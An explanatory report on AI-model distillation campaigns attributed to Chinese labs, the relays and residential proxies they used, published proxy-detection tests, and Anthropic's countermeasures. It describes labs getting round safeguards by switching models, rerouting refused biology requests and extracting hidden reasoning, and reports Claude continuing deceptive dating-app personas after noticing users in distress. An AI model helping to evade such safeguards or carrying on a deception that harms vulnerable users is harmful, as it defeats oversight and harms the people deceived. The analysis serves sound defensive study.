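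The forwarding also makes Kimi harder to judge. The Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) points out that anyone who rated Kimi on a forwarded answer was partly rating Claude. Moonshot's reliance on Claude would depend on the share of requests it forwarded and on how much the training data improved its models, and neither figure is public.

Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but the safeguards there spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which Anthropic says they chose because they thought the protections were weaker.

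Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought records of conversations that intermediaries had logged. Qian wrote that nobody had verified a systematic trade in such records. Anthropic's report is evidence of at least one buyer, but it gives no price or quantity.

The case against MiniMax's relay is more circumstantial. The relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges with those models. But an ordinary relay might also sell only foreign models, because people in China can use Chinese ones directly. The relay's hidden ownership is stronger evidence, since an honest business would have less reason to conceal who owns it.

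### Dating apps, virus research and other uses

The September report covers more than distillation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from invented people, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps used more than 4,700 of these personas to talk to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

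The studio made money when users in the United States bought more messages and matches. It also recruited real people, about one for every three invented ones, to make video calls and follow users on social media so the apps would seem genuine.

Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

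The studio got its access from Chinese resellers that rotated accounts and sent its requests through a proxy server in the United States. Anthropic publishes that server's address but doesn't describe it as a household connection.

Researchers have also used intermediaries to get AI help with sensitive biology. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available and routed their requests through US infrastructure. One user asked for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request.

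Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and acknowledges that such research can also help to develop vaccines.

The word "proxy" has several meanings in these cases, and some of the people involved used other ways to hide their location.

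| Who | Purpose | What Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-app studio in China | Fraud | Resellers and a US proxy server |
| Russian-speaking extortion group | Opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces | Residential proxies, but not for reaching Claude |
| Hackers in Changsha, China | Collecting web pages with 13 automated agents | "Commercial proxy exits" of an unstated type |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Planning influence campaigns | VPNs and foreign phone numbers |
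| Russian freelance team | Writing software for a drone swarm | Rented virtual servers |
| French-speaking activist hacker | Attacking European political groups | A local "proxy layer" that rotated stolen API keys |

The Alibaba case is the only one in which Anthropic says someone used residential proxies to reach Claude. Others may have used them without Anthropic knowing or mentioning it. But in the Iranian and Russian cases, people got past location restrictions with ordinary VPNs and rented servers, so household addresses may be needed only for certain kinds of account or larger operations.

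### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Other US companies report similar problems in less detail. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google have repeatedly complained of distillation attacks on their models, with OpenAI's complaints dating back to early 2025. In February 2026, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain the reasoning of its Gemini models, while Anthropic reported more than 100 times as many exchanges that month.

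In its best-known case, a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of stealing its customers' API keys and selling access to OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft hosts. Buyers used it to make harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. The group's software included a "reverse proxy", a program that passed requests on to Microsoft's servers. This is much closer to a relay than to a residential proxy.

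### The US advisory and its dates

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's second report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), cybersecurity agency CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The access routes they describe include cloud providers, services that combine many models, subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and relays.

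The most specific accusation has a problem with its dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 listed models came out after that, including these six:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
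| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

None of these six could have helped to train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, including a new R1 in May and several successors to V3 in the second half of the year. Most of the list makes sense if the agencies meant all of these versions. But DeepSeek could not have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because it came out at the end of September, so either the period or the list is wrong.

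Because of this error, the list isn't evidence that the January 2025 version of R1 was trained on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek could still have distilled other US models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available before R1.

The section on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, the month before Gemini 3 Pro. A later version of M2 could have benefited. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use commercially, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account or a relay to learn from it.

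The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that the figure isn't the full cost of developing the model, but that alone isn't evidence of distillation.

Their broadest conclusion is that distillation forms the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but measuring its importance would require comparing models trained with and without it.

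The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm it. The report describes only Zhipu trying to get data from Fable, and most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus.

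### What the accused say

The Chinese companies have said little. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't answer a query sent outside office hours. Alibaba hadn't replied to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, when the paper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

The Chinese government has answered more fully. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It says US companies have disclosed that they distilled many Chinese models themselves, and it accuses the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations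 and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the accusations smears.

The commerce ministry defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the main difference between the practice it defends and the one Anthropic alleges. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, often under licences that permit distillation, so a US company doesn't need a false identity to distil them. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, and its head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models.

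Critics also accuse Anthropic of acting in its own interest. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the company was trying to "kick away the ladder" for Chinese competitors. He said this in June, before Anthropic accused SenseTime too.

Anthropic does have a lot to gain, since it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February, it argued that distillation makes those restrictions more necessary, because Chinese progress that looks independent relies partly on US models. Its June letter also asked for penalties on organisations that use distillation in this way and for clearer antitrust rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026).

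These interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, especially for claims about how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. There is less reason to doubt that the accounts existed, because a company that invented millions of exchanges would risk being exposed. It shares its findings with governments and competitors, some of which can compare them with their own records.

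### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because only Anthropic has the request metadata and traffic. In February it said that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

Anthropic published web domains, app names and a server address for the dating-app network, which other investigators can look up. It published no comparable list for the seven AI companies. That may be justified, since a detailed account of how Anthropic recognised them would help them avoid detection.

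Because the relays were shared, Anthropic had to decide which requests from the shared accounts belonged to which company before it could give each one a total. It doesn't explain how it did this or how many requests it couldn't assign. Anthropic also describes the people behind the largest campaign as "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which leaves open who in the company, if anyone, approved it.

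The US agencies' accusations provide some support, but it isn't clear how much of it is independent. Five companies appear in both the advisory and Anthropic's September report. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report, so neither list is simply a copy of the other. But Anthropic gives its findings to the authorities, and the agencies may have relied on them for the companies on both lists.

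An investigation in China may be a better test. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed people who say China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. The regulator can demand records from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Anthropic cannot see. It also has no obvious reason to help Anthropic, so a finding that the companies forwarded the data would strongly support that part of the September report.

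## Can a website or AI provider recognise a residential proxy?

Anthropic hasn't said whether it recognised the residential proxies behind the Alibaba-linked accounts it banned. A provider can look for proxies by checking the IP address against a list, timing the connection, or looking for technical details that don't match. The best published tests catch about 98% of proxied connections in experiments. Real visitors are harder to sort, because few of them may be using proxies and some mobile networks produce timings much like those of a proxy.

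### Lists of addresses seen in proxy pools

Researchers measure a proxy network's size by sending test requests through it, which also gives them a list of its addresses. For *Inside Residential IP Proxies*, Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard sent nearly 70 million such requests through four services over 110 days in 2022. The requests arrived from more than 13 million addresses.

Websites can also buy a list of residential proxy addresses. IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, says in *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* that it monitors more than 110 proxy networks. A sample entry in its *Residential Proxy Detection* gives an address, the proxy service that used it (NetNut), the date IPinfo last saw it in that service's network, and the share of days on which it appeared (38%). A website could treat that address more cautiously than one that appeared once, a month ago.

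These lists go out of date quickly because home IP addresses pass from one user to another. Barnes and Tamayo, in *Residential Proxy Detection*, cite a study of Chinese services in which 91% of proxy addresses lasted less than ten days. If a website downloaded such a list monthly, most entries would be out of date before the next download.

A website can't easily build a good list of proxy addresses from its own visitors either. Chiapponi and colleagues tested three of the services for the full 110 days, and only about 16% to 23% of the addresses that reached a given server through those services came back to it. So once a website learns that an address belongs to a proxy network, it will probably never see that address in the network's traffic again.

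Internet companies hold addresses in blocks, so one response is to list suspicious blocks instead of individual addresses. Chiapponi and colleagues show how to do this with blocks of 256, but a block contains many innocent addresses. The team saw 6.7 million Oxylabs addresses in about 846,000 blocks. A website that refused all those blocks would shut out up to 217 million addresses.

Even an up-to-date list of proxy IP addresses can't distinguish a proxy customer from the family using the same address, which is why Comcast, a US internet provider, says checks based on IP addresses alone are no longer sufficient. Because companies resell access to proxy networks, an entry that names NetNut also doesn't show which company's customer sent a particular request.

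### Timing the two ends of a connection

The timing test can work on an address that nobody has listed. It relies on the fact that a proxied connection ends in two places. The exit node opens the basic connection to the provider's server, but the encrypted session runs all the way to the customer's machine. The server can time both:

1. The server accepts the basic connection and waits for an acknowledgement. The exit node sends one automatically, and it arrives after, say, 20 milliseconds (ms).
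2. The server sends its part of the encryption set-up. The exit node can't answer this message, so it passes it back through the gateway to the customer. The customer's reply arrives after 170 ms.
3. The server subtracts the first time from the second. The gap of 150 ms suggests that the connection has an extra leg behind the household's address.

If a person connects directly from the other side of the world, both responses might take about 200 ms. The gap between the two times would still be close to zero, so the test doesn't penalise people for living far from the server.

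In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this on 92.7 million connections between 22 rented machines around the world, some direct and others through Bright Data, Oxylabs, Proxyrack or Smartproxy. The gap was 20 ms or less for 97% of the direct connections, but for well under 1% of those through each proxy service. With a threshold of 50 ms, the test missed 1.93% of the proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the direct ones, for a reported accuracy of 99.01%. The team chose the threshold after trying several on its own data, which tends to make error rates look slightly lower than they would be on other data.

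Barnes and Tamayo later repeated the experiment with a different service, IPRoyal, and servers in five regions. The median gap was about 4 ms for direct connections and 246 to 265 ms for proxied ones. This is good evidence that the effect is real and large, at least for proxy services that do nothing to hide it.

*CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents a related test for companies that pay people to view advertisements. Some people use VPNs to pretend to be in countries with higher rewards. Many VPNs pass the basic connection through, which can leave nothing for the simpler test to compare, so the server also times replies from the visitor's browser and from the address itself. In the paper's example, a person in India uses a Canadian VPN to reach a server in the United States. The browser answers after 250 ms and the VPN server after 35 ms, a gap of 215 ms.

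The team tested 210 direct connections and 964 through VPNs, again with a threshold of 50 ms. The test wrongly flagged two of the direct connections (0.95%) and missed 14.1% of the VPN connections. The team's headline figure for missed VPNs is 2.9%, which excludes VPN servers within about 650 miles of the user, where the extra leg is too short to measure reliably, and some with false locations or wrong labels. The test did worst on connections from volunteers. Of those labelled as VPN connections, 36.1% fell below the threshold, largely because the volunteers were often close to their VPN server.

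Distance may matter less for residential proxies, because the traffic takes a detour through the gateway. In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi and colleagues looked separately at connections that started and ended in the same place, in regions where the proxy service had many exit nodes. The test missed only 0.78% of them. *CalcuLatency* used mostly VPNs, so it probably overstates how often a nearby residential proxy would go unnoticed.

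The timing test can't detect a relay's customer, however far away the customer is. The relay opens its own encrypted session with the AI provider, so both measurements end at the relay's server and the gap is close to zero, even if the person typing is in Beijing and the relay is in California. If the relay sends its traffic through a household, the test may reveal the extra leg between the relay and the exit node, but not the customer.

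### Phones, and proxy companies that change their timing

In *BADPASS*, the direct connections ran between well-connected machines in data centres. Phones can be a problem for the test because some mobile carriers split the basic connection near the antenna to make it faster. The acknowledgement then comes from the carrier's equipment and the encrypted reply comes from the phone, as happens with a proxy.

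*The Impact of the Client Environment on Residential IP Proxies Detection* (Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, 2023) measured this gap on a French 4G network, with 20 connections for each set-up. A phone that connected directly had a median gap of 10.5 ms on home Wi-Fi and 51.5 ms on 4G, just over the threshold. A laptop running Chrome over the phone's 4G connection had a median gap of 117 ms.

Those are small samples from one carrier, but the team also had data from real websites that used the test. It assumed that visitors who had completed a purchase were genuine customers, and found some with gaps above 50 ms. Among those on mobile networks, the median gap was 88.5 ms. The team didn't report what share of all mobile customers the test flagged.

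Raising the threshold to 88.5 ms would clear half of those flagged mobile customers, since that was their median. The test would then miss 3.43% of proxied connections in the original *BADPASS* data, instead of 1.93%. That seems worthwhile for an online shop, which loses money whenever it turns away a customer.

A proxy company that changes the timing of its traffic is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues had trained software to recognise proxied connections from the sizes and timing of as few as eight packets, the small units in which data travels. In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) tested the strongest version on new recordings. It caught 99% of proxied connections, but only 8% when they simulated a proxy company that altered its timing. They say that nobody has yet seen residential proxy services use such sophisticated methods, probably because internet companies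 haven't made much effort to detect them. If more companies used the test, proxy services might therefore start altering their timing to evade it.

Ali and colleagues then looked for something harder to disguise, using EarnApp, a Bright Data app that pays people to share their connection. A household's internet company can see both the exit node's tunnel to the gateway and its connections to websites, and the amounts of data in the two rise and fall together. The tunnel is also distinctive because it stays open for a long time and uploads a lot of data. Software trained on these traits recognised 98% of the tunnels and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other connections. An internet company is therefore better placed than an AI provider to find exit nodes, though it would have to analyse its customers' traffic.

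Only the last leg of the connection is visible to a website, so the team trained separate software for that case. It caught 98.15% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. It would probably do worse in practice, because the team tested one proxy company, simulated the household's browsing with automated scripts, and recorded the traffic on its own test device instead of on the websites' servers. The most useful traits for detection were again about timing, which the team didn't try altering in this part of the study.

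### Devices that don't match

Some tests check whether what a browser reports contradicts how the connection behaves. *A Multi-Functional Web Tool for Comprehensive Threat Detection Through IP Address Analysis* (2024) combines several such tests.

A browser normally tells each website which operating system it runs on. Operating systems also differ in how they set up a connection, so a server can often guess the system from the packets. Suppose a customer browses on a Windows laptop through an exit node on an Android TV box. The TV box opens the connection to the website, so the packets look like Android traffic, but the browser reports Windows. This mismatch suggests that two machines are involved. If the exit node is another Windows computer, there may be no mismatch.

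Another test uses WebRTC, a browser feature for video calls, which can reveal a visitor's own address even when their other traffic goes through a proxy. This can be very strong evidence when it works, because the website learns both addresses. But it also exposes people who use a proxy for privacy, a concern the paper acknowledges. The test can't be used on API traffic, which involves no browser.

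Some proxies also add a line to each web request showing that they forwarded it. According to Chiapponi and colleagues, residential proxies don't add this line, so a request without it may still have come through one.

A mismatch can have causes other than a residential proxy. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, a privacy service, can cause the same contradiction between the packets and the browser. Company networks that send all their employees' traffic through one server may do so too. The paper doesn't report how often these tests are right, so it is hard to know how much weight to give a mismatch.

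### Who else loses access when a website blocks an address

In much of the world, hundreds or thousands of customers share one address, because IPv4, the older and still widespread address system, doesn't have enough addresses for everyone. The internet company puts many homes or phones behind one address, much as a router does for the devices in a house.

*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measured how common heavily shared addresses are. The team used hourly request counts from one of the largest content delivery networks, which serve web pages for other companies. Traffic from a single home varies irregularly from hour to hour, but traffic from many homes forms a smooth daily wave with a dip at night. The team looked for addresses with such a wave over three days in July 2025. Tests on known home connections suggest that the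 method identifies addresses shared by at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met this standard, but they sent 41% of all IPv4 requests. In some countries, nearly everyone depends on these addresses.

| Place | Share of IPv4 requests from massively shared addresses | Share of active IPv4 addresses that are massively shared |
|---|---|---|
| World | 41% | 1.6% |
| Nicaragua | 97% | 39% |
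| Guatemala | 97% | 44% |
| Somalia | 97% | 62% |

These shared addresses account for 54% of IPv4 requests from customers of ordinary internet companies in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. European and North American networks got large numbers of addresses early and have less need to share them.

Suppose 1,000 subscribers share an IP address, five of them have an app with a proxy SDK, and the address is put on a list of residential proxies. A website that blocks the address stops the proxy traffic from those five devices, but also shuts out the other 995 subscribers, who can't easily find out why. If the website instead limited each address to 100 pages an hour, each subscriber would get an average of one page every ten hours.

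Hsu and colleagues didn't measure how many of these addresses carry residential proxy traffic, but their study does show who would suffer most from blocking every listed address. The number of people at risk is growing. Massively shared addresses sent 36% of IPv4 requests in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025.

The newer system, IPv6, has enough addresses to give each home its own range, and massively shared ranges account for only 5.6% of its traffic. Blocking an IPv6 range would therefore usually affect fewer people. But many networks still can't use IPv6. In Africa, less than a fifth of the traffic from massively shared IPv4 addresses comes from networks where the team found working IPv6 connections.

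### What it means when a test flags someone

A test for residential proxies can classify nearly every session correctly and still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. Suppose 100 of an AI provider's 10,000 sessions come through residential proxies. A test that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 would flag 95 proxied sessions and 198 direct ones. Only 32% of the flagged sessions would be proxied.

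The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 99 times as many direct sessions as proxied ones. If 20% of sessions were proxied, as might happen on a page that gives free credit to new accounts, 92% of the sessions flagged by the same test would actually be proxied. If only 0.1% were proxied, the figure would be less than 5%.

The published tests give very different results on the same 10,000 sessions, mainly because of their rates of false alarms.

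| Test | Proxied sessions caught, of 100 | Direct sessions wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged sessions that are proxied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| *BADPASS* | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| Ali and colleagues, for websites | 98 | 20 | 83% |
| *CalcuLatency*, counting nearby VPNs | 86 | 94 | 48% |

The bottom three rows assume that each test performs as well on an AI provider's visitors as it did in the study. That is doubtful for *BADPASS*, which had no phones in its data. If mobile networks raised its false alarm rate to 2%, its share would fall from 96% to 33%.

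The other two false-alarm rates come from very few people. Ali and colleagues tested 2,000 direct connections, so 0.2% is just four false alarms. With only 20 proxied connections alongside those 2,000, 83% of the flagged connections were proxied, and with ten it was 71%. In *CalcuLatency*, one of the two false alarms came from a volunteer who had iCloud Private Relay switched on, so the test was arguably right. Leaving that person out would raise the share in the table from 48% to about 65%.

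A provider could flag only sessions that fail two tests. If the second test had the same error rates as the one in the example and its errors were independent, the two together would catch 90 proxied sessions and wrongly flag about four direct ones, so 96% of the flagged sessions would be proxied. In practice the errors won't be independent, because someone on a mobile network may share an address with a proxy user and also have a long timing gap caused by the carrier's equipment. This is a particular concern in Africa, where mobile connections account for two-thirds of the massively shared IPv4 traffic from internet companies.

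It therefore makes sense to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely at an account, not to close it. Ramesh and colleagues say their own test must not be the only signal, and point out that most VPN users aren't attackers. Even a correct flag shows only how a visitor connected, which doesn't prove misuse.

### Bots that sign their requests

All of these tests try to catch visitors who are hiding something. Web Bot Auth, a scheme Cloudflare proposed in 2025, instead lets automated programs prove who runs them.

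Many bots identify themselves only with a line of text that names the browser or program, and anyone can copy that line. With Web Bot Auth, the bot's operator creates a pair of digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own web address. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. The signature covers details such as which website the request is for and when the signature expires, so a copied signature won't work on another website or after it expires.

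By 2026, early adopters of request signing included OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it makes when it browses for a user, and Amazon offers signing to customers who run agents in its cloud browser. A signature works from any IP address, so a website can admit a signed bot from a data centre, and the bot's operator has less reason to buy access to household IP addresses to avoid being blocked.

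A signature could help with AI agents and search tools that fetch pages when a person asks for something. Hsu and colleagues found that requests from one popular AI search engine rise and fall through the day as human traffic does, because people's questions trigger them. Some companies that run such tools treat each visit as the user's own and don't follow the instructions that websites publish for bots. A signature would let the website recognise these visits and decide how to handle them.

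A missing signature is very weak evidence that a request comes from a bot hiding what it is, because ordinary browsers and most bots don't sign requests. Suppose a website receives 6,000 requests from people, 3,000 from hidden bots, and 1,000 from honest bots, half of which sign. A request picked at random has a 30% chance of coming from a hidden bot. Among the 9,500 unsigned requests, the chance is 32%. Even if every honest bot signed, it would rise only to 33%, because requests from people and hidden bots would still be unsigned.

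A valid signature identifies the company that runs the bot but not the person giving it instructions, and a company can sign requests that a website doesn't want. The scheme would be more useful if websites refused all unsigned requests, but they would turn away nearly all their human visitors unless browsers also signed requests. If browsers did, people would have to give up some of their anonymity to read a web page.

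## What can misuse monitoring still do when the address says little?

A residential proxy leaves the customer's account, payment details and prompts visible to the AI provider, while a relay leaves only the prompts, mixed with those of other customers. How much this hampers monitoring depends on the task.

| Task | What a residential proxy weakens | What a relay weakens | What the provider still has |
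|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing regional limits | The location it infers from the address | Also the phone number, card and billing address | Language, working hours, whatever the prompts reveal |
| Limiting volume | Limits on each address | Limits on each customer | Limits on each account |
| Making bans last | Bans on addresses | Bans on customers, who move to another account | The account holder's card, phone and identity documents |
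| Spotting a pattern across accounts | Shared addresses | Traits that separate one customer from another | Repeated prompts, timing, traits of the relay's operator |
| Identifying a person for the police | The step from an address to a suspect | The name and payment behind the account | Whatever the person disclosed in prompts |

### Regions and bans

Prompts can reveal a location that the address hides. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users connected through VPNs, wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, and produced comments and cartoons against US technology policy. OpenAI judged that the accounts probably originated in China and banned them.

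Language alone is a weak clue to a user's location, because people in Singapore and elsewhere also write Simplified Chinese. The subject of the work can be a stronger clue. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a toxin researcher's account for evading its regional limits. The researcher had told Claude enough for Anthropic to learn that the work was part of a state-supported programme.

Banning an address achieves little when the customer can get another for a few cents. Banning an account works better if the provider recognises the same card, phone number or passport when the person tries again. But the provider has never seen those details for a relay's customer. If it bans the relay's account, the operator has to replace it, and the customer carries on. The platform that gave life scientists access to Claude came back within days of Anthropic's ban.

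### 860 exchanges a day

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, about 860 for each account. A person typing would have to send a message every 67 seconds for 16 hours to match that.

A programming assistant sends a new request after each file it reads or command it runs. At one request every 20 seconds, it would send 900 in five hours. A company's customer-service chatbot might send many times more through one API account. The daily number of requests alone therefore wouldn't distinguish Alibaba's accounts from those of heavy legitimate users.

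Other usage patterns might still reveal misuse. Most programmers stop at weekends and between projects, and few new customers use their full allowance from the first day, so accounts that do otherwise would look odd. So would thousands of accounts that start, stop and switch models together, even if each one seemed normal. Anthropic gives only totals for Alibaba, so it isn't clear how evenly the operators spread the work across accounts.

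A stricter limit would raise the operators' costs. With a cap of 200 exchanges a day per account, they would have needed 15,000 accounts, but the cap would also have interrupted many honest programmers. It would also have little effect on some campaigns. The accounts that forwarded Moonshot's customers to Claude averaged fewer than six requests a day. At six per account, three million exchanges in a day would take 500,000 accounts.

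### Traits that accounts share

Account linking means inferring that several accounts belong to one operator because they share traits such as payment details, timing or content. It works best when the provider combines several traits.

Suppose a provider finds one fraudulent account and compares it with a million honest ones. If 1% of the honest accounts use the same type of virtual payment card, that trait alone matches 10,000 of them. If 1% of the million also signed up in the same week, and 1% have the same browser settings, only about one honest account would match on all three, assuming the traits are independent. They often aren't, since students on a course, for example, might all sign up in the same week on identical university laptops.

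Alibaba's operators disguised their IP addresses, emails and payment cards, but they added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags. Switching to another household's IP address doesn't hide repeated wording. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the prompt to identify the accounts, and the prompt wouldn't have been proof on its own, since everyone who uses a popular programming tool may send the same built-in instructions.

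A proxy's IP address can also help link accounts to each other. When Anthropic investigated the relay account that served more than a dozen customers, it found that someone had opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. It traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned "account farm", a collection of accounts opened in bulk, had also used. The shared IP addresses connected the new account to the old ones, although they did not show where anyone was.

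This kind of linking identifies the relay. Picking out one customer's requests is much harder, especially if the relay's gateway keeps moving that customer between accounts. But the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so even a single request may show the provider what the person has been working on.

### Ban at once, or find the organisation first?

Anthropic says that it first tries to attribute relay accounts to a specific organisation, so that it can act against all of them together instead of banning them one by one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the same order, in which investigators work out who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows, and then ban the accounts.

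The argument for waiting to ban accounts is that a ban reveals which ones the provider has noticed. An operator who loses ten accounts can replace them and change whatever they had in common. But waiting lets the campaign continue, and at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each extra day gave its operators nearly three million more exchanges.

More recently, Anthropic has acted faster in at least some cases. By October 2026 it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report. An account that sends 860 exchanges a day sends about 70 in two hours. If every account lasted only that long, Alibaba's operators would have needed some 42,000 new ones a day to maintain their peak rate. But only some accounts were banned that quickly, and Alibaba had a second pool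 ready when it lost the first.

### Making the reasoning harder to copy

Claude writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Distillers want this text because it can teach a "student" model both the answer to a problem and how to work through it. 许 reports that Anthropic trained student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

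Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary and sends the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software can't read the encrypted block, but it sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Distillers have tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved references to it and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

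Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure:

1. When a block of reasoning comes back, the API checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote it.
2. If something has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have it discard the reasoning instead, and Claude then answers without it.
3. On some models, the API also discards reasoning that a different, unconnected account created.

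The third check makes it harder for distillers to carry their collected transcripts over to new accounts after a ban. It could also inconvenience relays. If a relay moves a customer to another account mid-conversation, Claude loses its earlier reasoning, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens.

The first check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation on new accounts. Distillers may therefore now pay more for older accounts. The check may also require honest developers to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through.

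Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that examine requests for signs of an extraction attempt, such as an instruction to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Their reported false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a programmer whose assistant sends 860 requests a day would have almost one wrongly blocked each day. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, so distillers pay for failed attempts, but honest customers also pay for some requests blocked by mistake.

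Hiding the reasoning keeps useful information from legitimate customers, even when it works as intended. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects to OpenAI's similar restrictions because users pay for this text and need it to notice when an automated task is going wrong. A company that lets an AI agent change its files may have good reason to read more than a summary. But if a provider showed such customers the full text, distillers could pose as customers to get it.

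### What the 90 to 99% counts

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, and describes this as early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the unit in which the reduction is measured.

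Anthropic made the measurement itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers found a method Anthropic can't detect, their tokens would be missing from the "after" figure and the reduction would look larger than it was. The estimate also doesn't cover ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect.

Even a 90% cut in a campaign's exchanges can leave a large number. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million, for example, would be about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three labs in its February report. A hundredth would be 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that report. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

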